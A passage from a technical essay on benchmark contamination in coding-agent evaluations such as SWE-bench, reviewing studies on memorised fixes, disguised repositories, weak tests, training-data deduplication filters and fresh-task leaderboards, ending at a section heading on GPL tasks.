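In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) used a simpler test that needs no prober. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed to change. The models couldn't see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

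OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, naming a correct file for 76% of the tasks. On tasks from projects outside SWE-bench, no model named a correct file more than 53% of the time. The paper takes the gap as evidence that the models had memorised something.

But it doesn't take a memory of the fix to name the file. Anyone who knows Django well could guess that a complaint about the username validator concerns `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. There are two explanations to separate:

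- **Recall:** the model has seen this particular fix and remembers part of it.
- **Familiarity:** the model knows the project's files, names and conventions, and would have the same advantage on a new bug.

Comparing a model's scores on SWE-bench tasks and on newer tasks from the same projects can help separate recall of individual fixes from familiarity with the projects. A model that knows Django but not the individual fixes should do about equally well on both sets of tasks. A drop on the newer tasks suggests recall, provided they are equally difficult and the model hasn't seen them. Any further drop on other projects suggests familiarity. Comparing SWE-bench only with other projects can't separate the two explanations, because both the tasks and the projects change.

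Liang, Garg and Moghaddam ran this comparison on 344 newer tasks from Django, SymPy (a library for symbolic mathematics) and scikit-learn. The results for o3 changed considerably between two versions of the paper:

| Tasks | June 2025 version | August 2025 version |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 76% |
| Newer tasks from SWE-bench projects | 66% | 59% |
| Tasks from other projects | 52% | 55% |

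In the June version, o3 drops 10 points on newer tasks from the same projects and another 14 on other projects, so familiarity looks slightly more important than recall. In the August version, the drops are 17 and 4 points, which makes recall look far more important. The August text still repeats some June figures, including the 53% limit for other projects, although its chart shows 55% for o3. The experiment supports the claim that both effects exist, but it doesn't establish precisely how much each contributes.

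The ten models in the June chart average 67% on SWE-bench Verified, 59% on the newer tasks and 46% on other projects. The drop therefore doesn't depend on o3, although its size might depend on how the tasks were chosen.

In SWE-bench Verified, 27% of issues revealed the file by quoting its path or an import statement, compared with 16.5% of issues from other projects. With these issues removed, o3's June scores were 70%, 58% and 46%, so quoted paths and import statements don't explain the gaps.

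The selection of the other tasks is a bigger problem. The tasks from outside projects were the earliest available issues from pandas and PyTorch, two widely used Python libraries. Projects reorganise their files as they grow, so a model that knows today's pandas well could name a file that didn't exist when the issue was written, and would look less familiar with pandas than it is. The newer tasks could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. They date from after SWE-bench was created in 2023, but the newest models came out in 2025 and may have trained on some of them, which would make the comparison underestimate recall.

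A later version of the paper, listed as *The SWE Bench Illusion* in the programme of the software engineering conference ICSE, adds a second test of whether the model can reproduce the reference version of a function. The score is the proportion of 5-grams (runs of five consecutive tokens) that match. It reached 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, compared with 18.2% and 13.9% on two sets of tasks outside the benchmark.

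These figures suggest the same thing, but a fixed function usually shares most of its lines with the faulty one. A model that knows the old function well will match many 5-grams even if it has never seen the fix. The June version of the paper objected to n-gram measures on similar grounds, because any correct solution shares a lot of text with the original.

### Disguising the repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the tasks and changed what the models could recognise. They disguised each repository in four ways:

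1. They reworded the issue.
2. They replaced the project's own names for files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.
3. They reordered the functions in the files that the gold patch changes.
4. They rewrote the code near the fix so that it looked different but behaved the same, bug included.

Software translated the agent's commands back to the real names, so the agent worked on a running copy of the project and its patch was checked with the usual tests.

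With all four changes in place, every model solved fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini model ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its larger loss isn't directly comparable.

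Changing the names alone lowered the three other models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which was most of the total drop. Rewording the issue lowered one of these models' scores by 2.0 points and did not lower the other two. The models seem to recognise the code much more than the wording of the problem.

The disguise also made the agents search more. More than 80% of their extra actions were for exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. In one Django task, an agent went from 37 actions to 217 and still submitted the same patch. It had lost its knowledge of where to look, which is at least as consistent with familiarity with the repository as with recall of the fix.

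The new names might also have made the code harder for anyone to understand, since a reader can guess what a class holds from the name `QuerySet` but not from `LedgerSuite`. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, so the researchers concluded that the disguise doesn't by itself make tasks harder.

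That check is useful but small. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the newer tasks. It had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a similar loss on the newer set would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The newer tasks also come from a different benchmark with a different mix of projects. Disguising new tasks from Django and the other SWE-bench projects would be more informative. If the model lost as large a share of its successes there as on the old tasks, familiarity with the projects would explain the loss. Recall of the old answers would explain it if the disguise had no effect on the new tasks.

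A second experiment gives some evidence of familiarity. It asked models how three other repositories work, with no bug to fix. The disguise still lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.35 to 65.71, again mostly because of the names, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost only about half a point.

Before these experiments, Chen and colleagues also measured something close to the contamination rate missing from OpenAI's audit. Human experts showed a model each issue piece by piece, without the code, and recorded any correct details it added. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, but that count includes naming the right file or function, which familiarity can explain. For more than 18% of the tasks, or over 90 of the 500, the models gave specific details of the patch or its tests. This is better evidence of recall, although a model might work out a one-line fix from a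 detailed issue, and the experts had to judge when that had happened.

### Answers written in the issue

A model can also copy an answer it has never seen in training, because some issues contain the solution. Someone who reports a bug has often found the faulty line and, like Grosse, may propose a fix.

For *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues read 251 patches from SWE-agent, an early coding agent running on GPT-4, that had passed all the tests on the full SWE-bench. For 82 of them (32.67%), the solution was in the issue or in the comments below it. In one SymPy case, the issue gave the exact code for the fix. The share was almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, at 37 of 112 passing patches, so OpenAI's screening hadn't removed such tasks.

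The 32.67% figure probably overstates how often the agent could copy a solution, because Aleithan and colleagues count comments as part of the input, while the standard task gives a model only the issue text. A solution that appears only in the comments would still help a model that had read those comments during training, which would be contamination.

Another 78 patches, or 31.08%, passed because the tests were too weak to catch an incorrect, incomplete or misplaced change. Removing both groups left 91 acceptable patches out of 2,294 tasks, a success rate of 3.97%. The paper compares this with a starting rate of 12.47%, which counts 286 tasks initially marked as solved, but only 251 of them were confirmed in the logs. The confirmed rate was 10.9%. One passage also gives the final rate as 5.49%, which doesn't match the count of 91. *Revisiting SWE-Bench* (Aleithan, 2025) still gives 3.97%.

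The problem remains in models newer than GPT-4. Wu and colleagues looked at 61 tasks that all ten of the leaderboard's best agents had solved even though the fix was apparently missing from their training data. In 21 of these tasks, the issue contained a direct hint at the solution. None of 25 similar tasks that all ten agents failed had such a hint.

Weak tests remain common too. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, a drop that measures the weakness of the original tests rather than contamination.

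Removing benchmark material from a training set can stop a model from reproducing a memorized fix, but the model will still see any hints in the issue during evaluation, and weak tests will still accept incorrect fixes.

### How many points contamination adds

Finding that a model has seen an answer doesn't show that the answer changed its score, since it might have solved the task anyway. *LeakScale* (2026) argues that contamination should be measured as the effect of an intervention:

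effect = score after training with the benchmark's answers − score after the same training without them

Researchers can directly measure how much seeing the answers raises a model's score only if they control its training, and the closest experiments used tests other than coding benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of a small Qwen model fine-tuned on different data. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. Another, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks, averaged 53.27%. A third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.18%, so the larger clean dataset raised the score more than the benchmark answers did.

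*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases. Including the test set in the training data of Llama-2 models widened the gap between the two scores by about 19 percentage points. Training only on the legitimate training questions left the gap almost unchanged.

Neither figure carries over to coding models. Both experiments fine-tuned a model on the answers, and in this short final stage of training the answers made up a sizeable part of the data or strongly influenced the model. A model trained on Django's fix among trillions of other tokens should usually remember it less well. The small effect of rewording in Chen and colleagues' experiment also suggests that paraphrasing is a poor test for coding agents, because an agent given a reworded issue still reads familiar code.

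Wu and colleagues estimated the effect for SWE-bench Verified by comparing tasks. Their method first tests whether a model has trained on a repository by giving it the beginnings of distinctive passages and counting how often it completes them correctly. It then checks whether the gold patch, or equivalent code, was in the last version of the repository before the model's training cut-off. They count a task as contaminated if both are true. On models whose training data is known, the method correctly flagged about 98% of the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the clean ones.

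The ten best agents on the leaderboard as of October 2025 scored between 4 and 8 points lower on the clean tasks than on the whole benchmark. The paper emphasises a relative drop of more than 20% on tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, but there are only 42 such tasks, and at most 25 of them are in the clean set.

Difficulty also explains part of the overall drop. The figures for the leading agent, ByteDance's TRAE, show how:

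| Time a developer would need | Solved, all tasks | Solved, clean tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

Tasks that take one to four hours make up 8% of the benchmark but 14% of the clean set. Reweighting TRAE's clean-set results to match the whole benchmark's mix of task lengths raises its score to 77.6% and reduces its drop from 4.1 points to 1.2. The same correction reduces the drop for the tenth agent, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, from 8.3 points to 5.3.

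Even the corrected figures could be wrong in either direction. Many of the "clean" tasks are ones whose fixes developers later rewrote or removed. Code that needs repeated rewriting may be harder to repair, which would exaggerate the effect of contamination. But the method covers only repository files, so a task can count as clean even if the model saw its fix in a pull request, as long as that fix is no longer in the latest version. The method may therefore miss a good deal of contamination in models trained on pull requests.

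Wu and colleagues also report that the effect shrinks in newer models, from a relative drop of 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for the model behind TRAE. Relative drops look large when the original score is low. In percentage points, GPT-4 lost 9.5, GPT-4o 13.9, GPT-5 7.4 and TRAE 4.1, so the loss still shrinks after GPT-4o, but much less sharply. Strong models plausibly depend less on memory because they can solve most of the tasks without it.

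A model can fail a task even if it saw the fix in training. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all ten agents failed even though the gold patch was probably in their training data. In 16 of these tasks, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

Developers can check their own models more closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one such check, according to a summary on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's GitHub site. A judge model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, giving weight to exact copying and distinctive comments but not to code that any competent solver would write. Anthropic then dropped every task flagged for any model in the comparison. At the reference threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in three versions of SWE-bench and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

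That figure measures one model's lead over another when both may have seen the answers, so it can't show how much contamination raised either score. The Llama-2 paper makes the related point that leaked answers can inflate scores while leaving the ranking of models mostly unchanged.

Rankings are less reliable when they compare two training sets. If a builder trains one base model on two collections of pull requests, and only one collection contains SWE-bench fixes, anything the base model has already memorized affects both results, but the extra fixes help only one. A lead of three or four points could come entirely from contamination, and many published differences between datasets are no larger than that. The builder could check by removing the benchmark's pull requests from the contaminated collection and training the same base model again. None of the studies here did this for a coding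 model, so how many points a leaked pull request adds is still unknown.

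## Removing benchmark material from the training data

A dataset builder can remove leaked benchmark answers without knowing how many points they add to a score. The cheapest checks only compare repository names. The most expensive compare the meaning of millions of texts and can take days on specialised hardware. Zhu and colleagues describe an unusually full set of checks for Clean-PR. Applied to the fix for Django's username rule, checks like theirs should catch these copies:

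| Where the fix appears | First check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Django's own pull request | Repository blocklist |
| A pull request within a fork of Django | Fork list |
| A pull request in another project that edits an exact copy of `validators.py` | File hash |
| The same, but someone has changed a comment in the copy | n-gram match |
| A pull request that quotes Grosse's issue and fixes it differently | Issue-text comparison |
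| A fix for the same mistake in unrelated code | Embedding search, if any |

### Blocking repositories and their forks

The builder first lists the repositories behind the benchmark and drops every pull request from them. Zeng et al. and Zhao et al. both did this for SWE-bench Verified. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a project that mid-trained general-purpose Qwen models on millions of pull requests, describes the same step. The full SWE-bench, the 300-task Lite version and SWE-bench Verified all draw on the same 12 repositories, so one list covers all three.

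Filtering out the 12 SWE-bench repositories by name misses their forks, which have different names. The cloud company Nebius also excluded forks when it built SWE-bench Extra, a training set of 6,411 tasks, according to its *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. Most forks are easy to find because GitHub records the parent of each one. But if someone downloads Django and uploads it as a new repository, GitHub has no record of the connection.

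Projects also move between GitHub accounts. Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages and one of the 12 projects, was at `kennethreitz/requests` before it moved to `psf/requests`. A builder using old event logs needs both names, or GitHub's numeric repository identifier, which stays the same after a move.

### Matching whole files

A blocklist misses Django code that other projects have copied. To find these copies, Zhu and colleagues use SHA-256 to compute a 256-bit fingerprint, or hash, of every source file in the training data. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. Zhu and colleagues flag an example if any of its files has the same hash as a version from the benchmark's repositories. They include versions from the whole period that the tasks cover, because a project may have copied Django at any point.

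Comparing file hashes is fast and finds unchanged vendored files under any name. However, changing a single character changes the hash, so the check misses a copy with an extra copyright line or different line endings. It can also flag files that nobody copied. Many Python packages contain an empty `__init__.py`, and all empty files have the same hash, so the builder has to exempt empty files.

### Matching runs of tokens

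Builders find partial copies by comparing n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive tokens. Zhu and colleagues drop a training example if its code shares even one 15-gram with a gold patch. A smaller *n* would catch shorter copied passages but also more code that matches by chance.

A rule based on a single match treats a copied line like a copied solution. *daVinci-Dev* uses a graded measure for two other benchmarks: HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and EvalPlus, which adds stricter tests to such exercises. For a benchmark item *e* and a training document *x*, the measure is

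leakage ratio(*e*, *x*) = |*G*ₑ ∩ *G*ₓ| / |*G*ₑ|

where *G*ₑ and *G*ₓ are the sets of different 13-grams in the item and the document. The item's text includes both the exercise and its reference solution. The ratio is the share of the item's 13-grams that also occur in the document, and an item's contamination score is its highest ratio with any document.

Suppose an item has 40 tokens and no repeated 13-grams, so it contains 40 − 13 + 1 = 28 distinct 13-grams. A training document that copies a run of 20 tokens from the item shares 20 − 13 + 1 = 8 of them, so the ratio is 8/28, or about 0.29. The ratio is well below one half even though the document contains half of the item, because a 13-gram counts only if all its tokens match.

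*daVinci-Dev* sets the threshold at 0.10, which its developers chose by hand after looking at examples with high overlap. The 40-token item reaches this with three shared 13-grams, which a copied run of 15 tokens contains. A 400-token item needs 39 shared 13-grams, or a run of 51 tokens. Short items therefore cross the threshold more easily, even when the match is only a common phrase.

The check flagged 24 HumanEval tasks, and the developers removed them from the test instead of removing the matching documents from the training data. This preserves training data, but the resulting score covers only 140 of the 164 tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on the full benchmark. *ReMaRL* (2026) instead removed a training problem that was a near-copy of a HumanEval task. The problem came from KodCode, a public collection of programming problems for training. *ReMaRL* also set aside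 156 other training examples as a precaution, including uncertain matches and common elementary exercises. Removing training examples is usually the better choice, because a training set can lose a few hundred examples much more easily than a small benchmark can lose 15% of its tasks.

### Renamed variables

A copier can defeat n-gram matching by changing very little. This code adds up the cost of an order:

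```python
total = 0
for item in items:
    total += item.price * item.quantity
return total
```

If each name, number and symbol counts as one token, the code has 19 tokens and seven 13-grams. All seven include the `total` at the start of the third line. Renaming `total` to `cost` throughout leaves no matching 13-gram, so the leakage ratio falls from 1 to 0, although the program does the same thing. Even in the 40-token item, changing just the 13th, 26th and 39th tokens would alter every 13-gram.

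One remedy is to remove the names before comparing, as *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) does for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It strips variable names and constants from the training and benchmark proofs, then discards any training example whose remaining structure is nearly identical to that of a benchmark proof. It also uses n-grams of five tokens for Lean, compared with ten for English, because formal code has a smaller vocabulary.

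With ordinary code, ignoring names would produce more false matches, because a loop that adds up the cost of an order would look the same as one that adds up the areas of rectangles.

### Common code that looks like a leak

False matches are frequent even when the names are left in. In *CIDR*, Savenkov (2026) describes a collection of private companies' code and an experiment training a small model on part of it. Before training, Savenkov removed every file that shared at least one 13-gram with a solution from HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python exercises) or translations of either into other languages.

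The filter removed 907 of 404,720 files, or 0.22%. The matches involved only ten benchmark tasks, and 380 of them were to the same task, a common way of splitting a list in PHP. Savenkov concludes that most of the removed files contained short, generic idioms rather than copied solutions. This is plausible, since independent programmers often write such code the same way.

These false positives did very little harm, so it made sense to remove the files anyway. But they make the number of removed files a poor estimate of the amount of contamination. A builder who reports removing 907 contaminated files may have found only a few real leaks, or none.

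Gold patches are diffs, which usually show a few unchanged lines around each edit. Those lines were in the project before the fix, so if the n-gram index includes them, a training example with only the old, faulty code can match. If the index leaves them out, a very short fix may have fewer than 15 tokens and never match. Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether they included the unchanged lines.

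### Comparing issue texts

Training data can also contain a benchmark's problem without its answer. Zhu and colleagues compare issue descriptions using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of elements two sets share by the number in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The elements can be words or n-grams. Suppose someone else reports the bug in Grosse's title, "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames", as "UsernameValidator accepts usernames with trailing newline". The two titles have eight distinct words between them and share four, so *J* is 0.5. Clean-PR excludes examples only above 0.5, so the same rule applied to the words of these titles would narrowly miss an obvious paraphrase.

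Jaccard similarity also falls when one text is much longer than the other. If a benchmark issue has 100 distinct words, and a pull request with 250 distinct words quotes all of it, *J* is only 0.4 and the example stays in the training data. Dividing the overlap by the size of the benchmark item alone, as the leakage ratio does, would give 1.

Short texts can produce false matches. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) checked a code-search benchmark for 1C, a business-software platform with its own programming language. In one part of the benchmark, 46 questions exactly matched questions in the training data. All 46 were generic titles of 12 words or fewer, such as "Copy an array". None had the same code as its answer in both places, so checking questions and answers together would have flagged none of them.

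### Searching by meaning

The checks described so far detect shared text, so they miss a solution that someone has rewritten from scratch. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) calls a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark item. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and reverses the result at the end. The training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, includes a recursive function that does the same job but shares almost no text with the reference solution.

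Spiesberger and colleagues ran several standard filters on the semantic duplicates they found in Olmo's data. For CodeForces, a set of competition problems, the best filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates. Olmo's developers had already filtered this data, which probably removed the easiest copies, so the filters may do better on raw data. Still, a builder who has run only text-matching filters can't assume that rewritten answers are rare.

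Finding rewritten answers takes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

A simple filter is a similarity cut-off. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated code review, excludes pull requests with a similarity above 0.85 to known benchmark repositories. But no cut-off cleanly separates duplicates from other examples. In Spiesberger and colleagues' sample, 60% to 85% of the pairs above 0.8 were real duplicates, so a cut-off there would discard many non-duplicates and miss the duplicates below it. Embedding models also give different similarity scores, so a cut-off that works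 with one may be wrong for another.

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find candidate duplicates, which a language model then judged. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that human annotators had labelled as non-duplicates, but it missed up to 30% of cases where the benchmark problem was a special case of the training problem. The search also takes a lot of computation, as computing embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end graphics processors.

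A builder may have reason to keep some of what such a search finds. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MBPP, its score rose from 46.4% to 55.1% on that half and to 53.6% on the other half. Training on texts with similar embeddings that weren't duplicates gave 48.8%, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. The rewritten exercises also raised the model's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of what it learned was useful outside MBPP.

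The same problem arises with pull requests. Suppose another web framework made Django's mistake with `$` and fixed it with `\Z`. That pull request would help a model with the username task, but it would also teach the model a fact about Python that applies to many other projects. Removing it would make the benchmark a stricter test, but the model would lose a good training example. If the pull request instead ported Django's own fix to a renamed copy of Django, the case for removing it would be much clearer.

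### Did Clean-PR's filters work?

Zhu and colleagues also used embeddings to look for leaks that their filters had missed. If such leaks were raising the score, the model should do better on tasks that closely resemble something in its training data. They compared the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with about 390,000 Python pull requests from Clean-PR, using the issue and patch together, and recorded each task's similarity to its closest match. They then split the tasks into five equal groups:

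| Group | Similarity to closest match | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---:|
| Most similar | 0.76 to 0.94 | 25.0% |
| Second | 0.72 to 0.76 | 33.0% |
| Third | 0.67 to 0.72 | 34.0% |
| Fourth | 0.61 to 0.67 | 30.0% |
| Least similar | 0.35 to 0.61 | 31.0% |

The most similar tasks had the lowest success rate. Across all 500 tasks, similarity and success had a slight negative correlation that was not statistically significant (*r* = −0.061, *p* = 0.184). Zhu and colleagues read the ten most similar pairs and found ordinary coding idioms, not copied fixes. They conclude that generalisation explains the model's gains better than contamination does.

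The check does make widespread leakage less likely, but it can't rule out a few points' worth. Each group has only 100 tasks, so the standard error of the six-point difference between the top and bottom groups is

√(0.25 × 0.75/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18 points worse for the most similar tasks to 6 points better. The correlation uses all the tasks and is more informative. Its interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.03, which leaves little room for a strong positive relationship.

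Difficulty is a bigger problem than sample size, because the most similar tasks might be harder for unrelated reasons. If leaked fixes had raised the model's solve rate on those tasks from 15% to 25%, the table would look the same, even though contamination had added two points to the overall score.

Zhu and colleagues could control for difficulty using the model they already fine-tuned without pull-request training. Splitting its results into the same five groups would show where training on Clean-PR helped most. A much larger gain on the most similar tasks would be a warning sign, though relevant, legitimate training examples could also produce it.

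The check also records only each task's closest match, which may not be the one that leaks the answer. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, the closest match was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 75.9% had at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches. The pattern may be different for pull requests, but reading more than ten pairs would be worthwhile.

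### What the filters can't reach

Filtering a new dataset doesn't remove benchmark material that the base model has already learned. Comparing two models built on the same base only partly solves this problem. Training on Clean-PR raised the share of patches that could be applied to the code from 81.8% to 95.2%. If the base model had memorized a fix but produced it in an unusable format, training on clean data could correct the format and so lead to a solved task.

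If a base model's training data is public, a builder can search it for the benchmark, but someone still has to run the search. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers had reported scores on that benchmark and have since corrected the mistake.

A blocklist also fails to protect benchmarks it doesn't name. Clean-PR's list covers SWE-bench Lite and Verified, but Zhu and colleagues also tested their model on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which has 300 tasks in seven other languages. The model solved 12.3% of them, compared with 7.0% for the version without pull-request training, a difference of 16 tasks. The multilingual fine-tuning data had no overlap with Multi-SWE-bench. Zhu and colleagues describe no such check for the two million pull requests the model was trained on first,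 though there is no evidence that leaks caused the gain.

A dataset can also exclude its builder's benchmark but still overlap with someone else's evaluation. *SWE-Tester* (2026) trains models to write tests that reproduce a reported bug. It excludes the repositories in its own benchmark, SWT-Bench, but includes 1,529 examples from pandas, more than from any other project. The experiment described earlier that asked models to name the faulty file used pandas as one of its projects from outside SWE-bench. Pandas would no longer be an unseen project for a model trained on SWE-Tester's data.

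If builders publish each example's repository and commit, later users can filter the data again for a new benchmark. Users can't assume that someone else has already filtered it. *ReMaRL* inspected the published code of earlier projects that trained on KodCode and found two that loaded the data without checking it against any benchmark. Once a model has finished training, the only options are to retrain it on the refiltered data or test it on a different benchmark.

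### Whole repositories or single pull requests

A dataset builder could remove only the pull requests that became benchmark tasks, instead of excluding Django entirely. This keeps far more data, since only about one in forty of the pull requests collected for SWE-bench became a task.

Removing individual pull requests leaves many of the answers behind. Clean-PR's format includes the old version of each edited file, so any later pull request that changes `validators.py` would show the model the corrected username rule. In *daVinci-Dev*, the training objective covers the whole text, so the model would also be trained to reproduce the corrected file. Projects also copy important fixes into older releases through separate pull requests. A builder could search for all these copies, but would then depend on the same imperfect matching methods.

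Blocking a whole repository also limits the model's familiarity with the project, and that familiarity alone can raise scores. This matters most when comparing datasets, because one with thousands of Django pull requests would have an advantage on a benchmark that includes Django, even if it taught the model nothing about other projects.

Excluding the repositories used by a single benchmark removes little training data. Clean-PR takes at most 2,000 pull requests from any repository, so the 12 SWE-bench projects could have added no more than 24,000 to a corpus of two million, or 1.2%. Excluding the repositories of several benchmarks can remove much more. Zhu and colleagues list 39 repositories for Multi-SWE-bench, 21 for SWE-PolyBench and 164 for SWE-bench-Live. With SWE-bench's 12, the total is 236 if none overlap. At 2,000 pull requests each, they could supply 472,000, or 23% of the size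 of Clean-PR's training portion. The real figure would be lower because many projects have fewer pull requests, but benchmark builders tend to choose popular, well-tested projects, which are also good sources of training data.

A compromise is to keep a project's pull requests only up to the base commit of its oldest benchmark task. These pull requests can't contain later fixes, but training on them still makes the model more familiar with the project. If the oldest task dates from early in the project's history, few pull requests may remain.

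Whole-repository blocking is the better choice for research that compares datasets, because it has little downside and makes the result much easier to interpret. It makes less sense for a product, because many users of a coding model work with Django or scikit-learn and benefit if the model knows those projects well. A company can train on everything and use tests newer than its training data, or it can train a second version without the blocked projects and report that version's score. The second version could be trained on only part of the remaining data to save time. Mid-training on all of Clean-PR took Zhu and colleagues 259 hours on 32 graphics processors, but the Python part alone took about 60.

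## Choosing tests the training data has not reached

Developers who can't be sure that their training data is clean can look for a test whose answers it is unlikely to contain. There are three main options, and each has its own weakness:

| Test | What keeps the answers out of training data | How the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the training data | Nobody had written the fixes yet | Later models train on them |
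| Tasks from copyleft projects | Developers avoid GPL code | Some developers use it anyway, and copies circulate |
| Private tasks | Outsiders have no access to the code | The owner sells the code, or testing exposes it |

### Tasks newer than the model

Badertdinov and colleagues use the SWE-rebench pipeline to keep turning newly resolved issues into test tasks. They compare the dates of each issue and pull request with each model's release date. If a test includes any issue created before the model's release, their leaderboard marks the result in red as potentially contaminated.

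This rule is stricter than necessary, because training data usually ends months before a model's release. The version of GPT-5.4 on the leaderboard dates from 5 March 2026, so the rule flags its results on February's tasks, although it probably never trained on them. But companies don't always publish a training cut-off, and a release date is easy to check.

The SWE-rebench team runs most models itself, five times each, with the same simple agent and prompts. On its leaderboard for February 2026, which has 57 tasks from 46 repositories, Claude Opus 4.6 comes first with 65.3%. The next 19 entries score between 58.0% and 64.4%.

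The leaderboard lists Claude's standard error as 0.66 points, but this covers only the variation between runs on the same tasks. The choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 6 points. This additional error matters less when comparing two models on the same 57 tasks than when comparing scores from different months.

### Contaminated or just harder?

A lower score on newer tasks could mean that the model had seen the older ones, or that the newer ones are harder. Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April. Of the 13 model configurations they tested, only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the newer tasks. The table compares it with the four models in the test that came out in 2024, before any of the tasks existed:

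| Model | January tasks | March–April tasks | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.2% | 11.2% | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.2% | 9.3% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2.7% | 3.2% | +0.5 |

The older models can serve as a control for difficulty:

estimated effect = drop for the model in question − average drop for the older models

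The older models gained almost 2 points on average, so the newer tasks don't seem to be harder. GPT-4.1 fell about 6 points relative to them. Contamination could explain this only if OpenAI used later data for fine-tuning, because it gives the model's knowledge cut-off as June 2024, seven months before the earliest of these tasks. Judging by the percentages, the sets have only about 117 and 105 tasks, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

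Badertdinov and colleagues also compared the newer tasks with SWE-bench Verified. All seven open models in that comparison did worse on the newer tasks, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%. Contamination may explain some of the drop, but the two benchmarks also use different projects and screen tasks differently. People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench's automatic checks let through some tasks that nobody could solve from the issue alone.

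Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 removes some of these differences, but it gives only weak evidence that the update helped on SWE-benchVerified alone. The March version scores 4.5 points higher than the December version on that benchmark and 0.6 points lower on the newer tasks. On the January tasks, though, the March version scores 2.6 points higher.

The 2026 results don't show a clear drop either. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 37.9% on the January tasks to 58.5% on the February ones. Between the two, SWE-rebench removed an 80-step limit and, for some tasks, began giving models the names of functions that the hidden tests call. The new tasks and method together raised the score by about 20 points, so a fall of four or five points from one period to another is weak evidence of contamination.

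Fresh tasks can also end up in training data once they are published. In June 2026, Andriushchenko (2026), a member of the SWE-rebench team, published 860 of the leaderboard's tasks with working environments, and the team adds more every month. This lets others repeat the tests, but it also lets them train on the tasks. The team also released the 32,079 training tasks in *SWE-rebench V2*. A developer who trains on either collection needs test tasks from after that collection's last update.

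Testing on recent tasks protects against a model recalling a particular fix, but the model may still be familiar with the project. For example, SWE-rebench's tasks for November 2025 include one from SymPy, a project also used in SWE-bench.

### Tasks under the GPL

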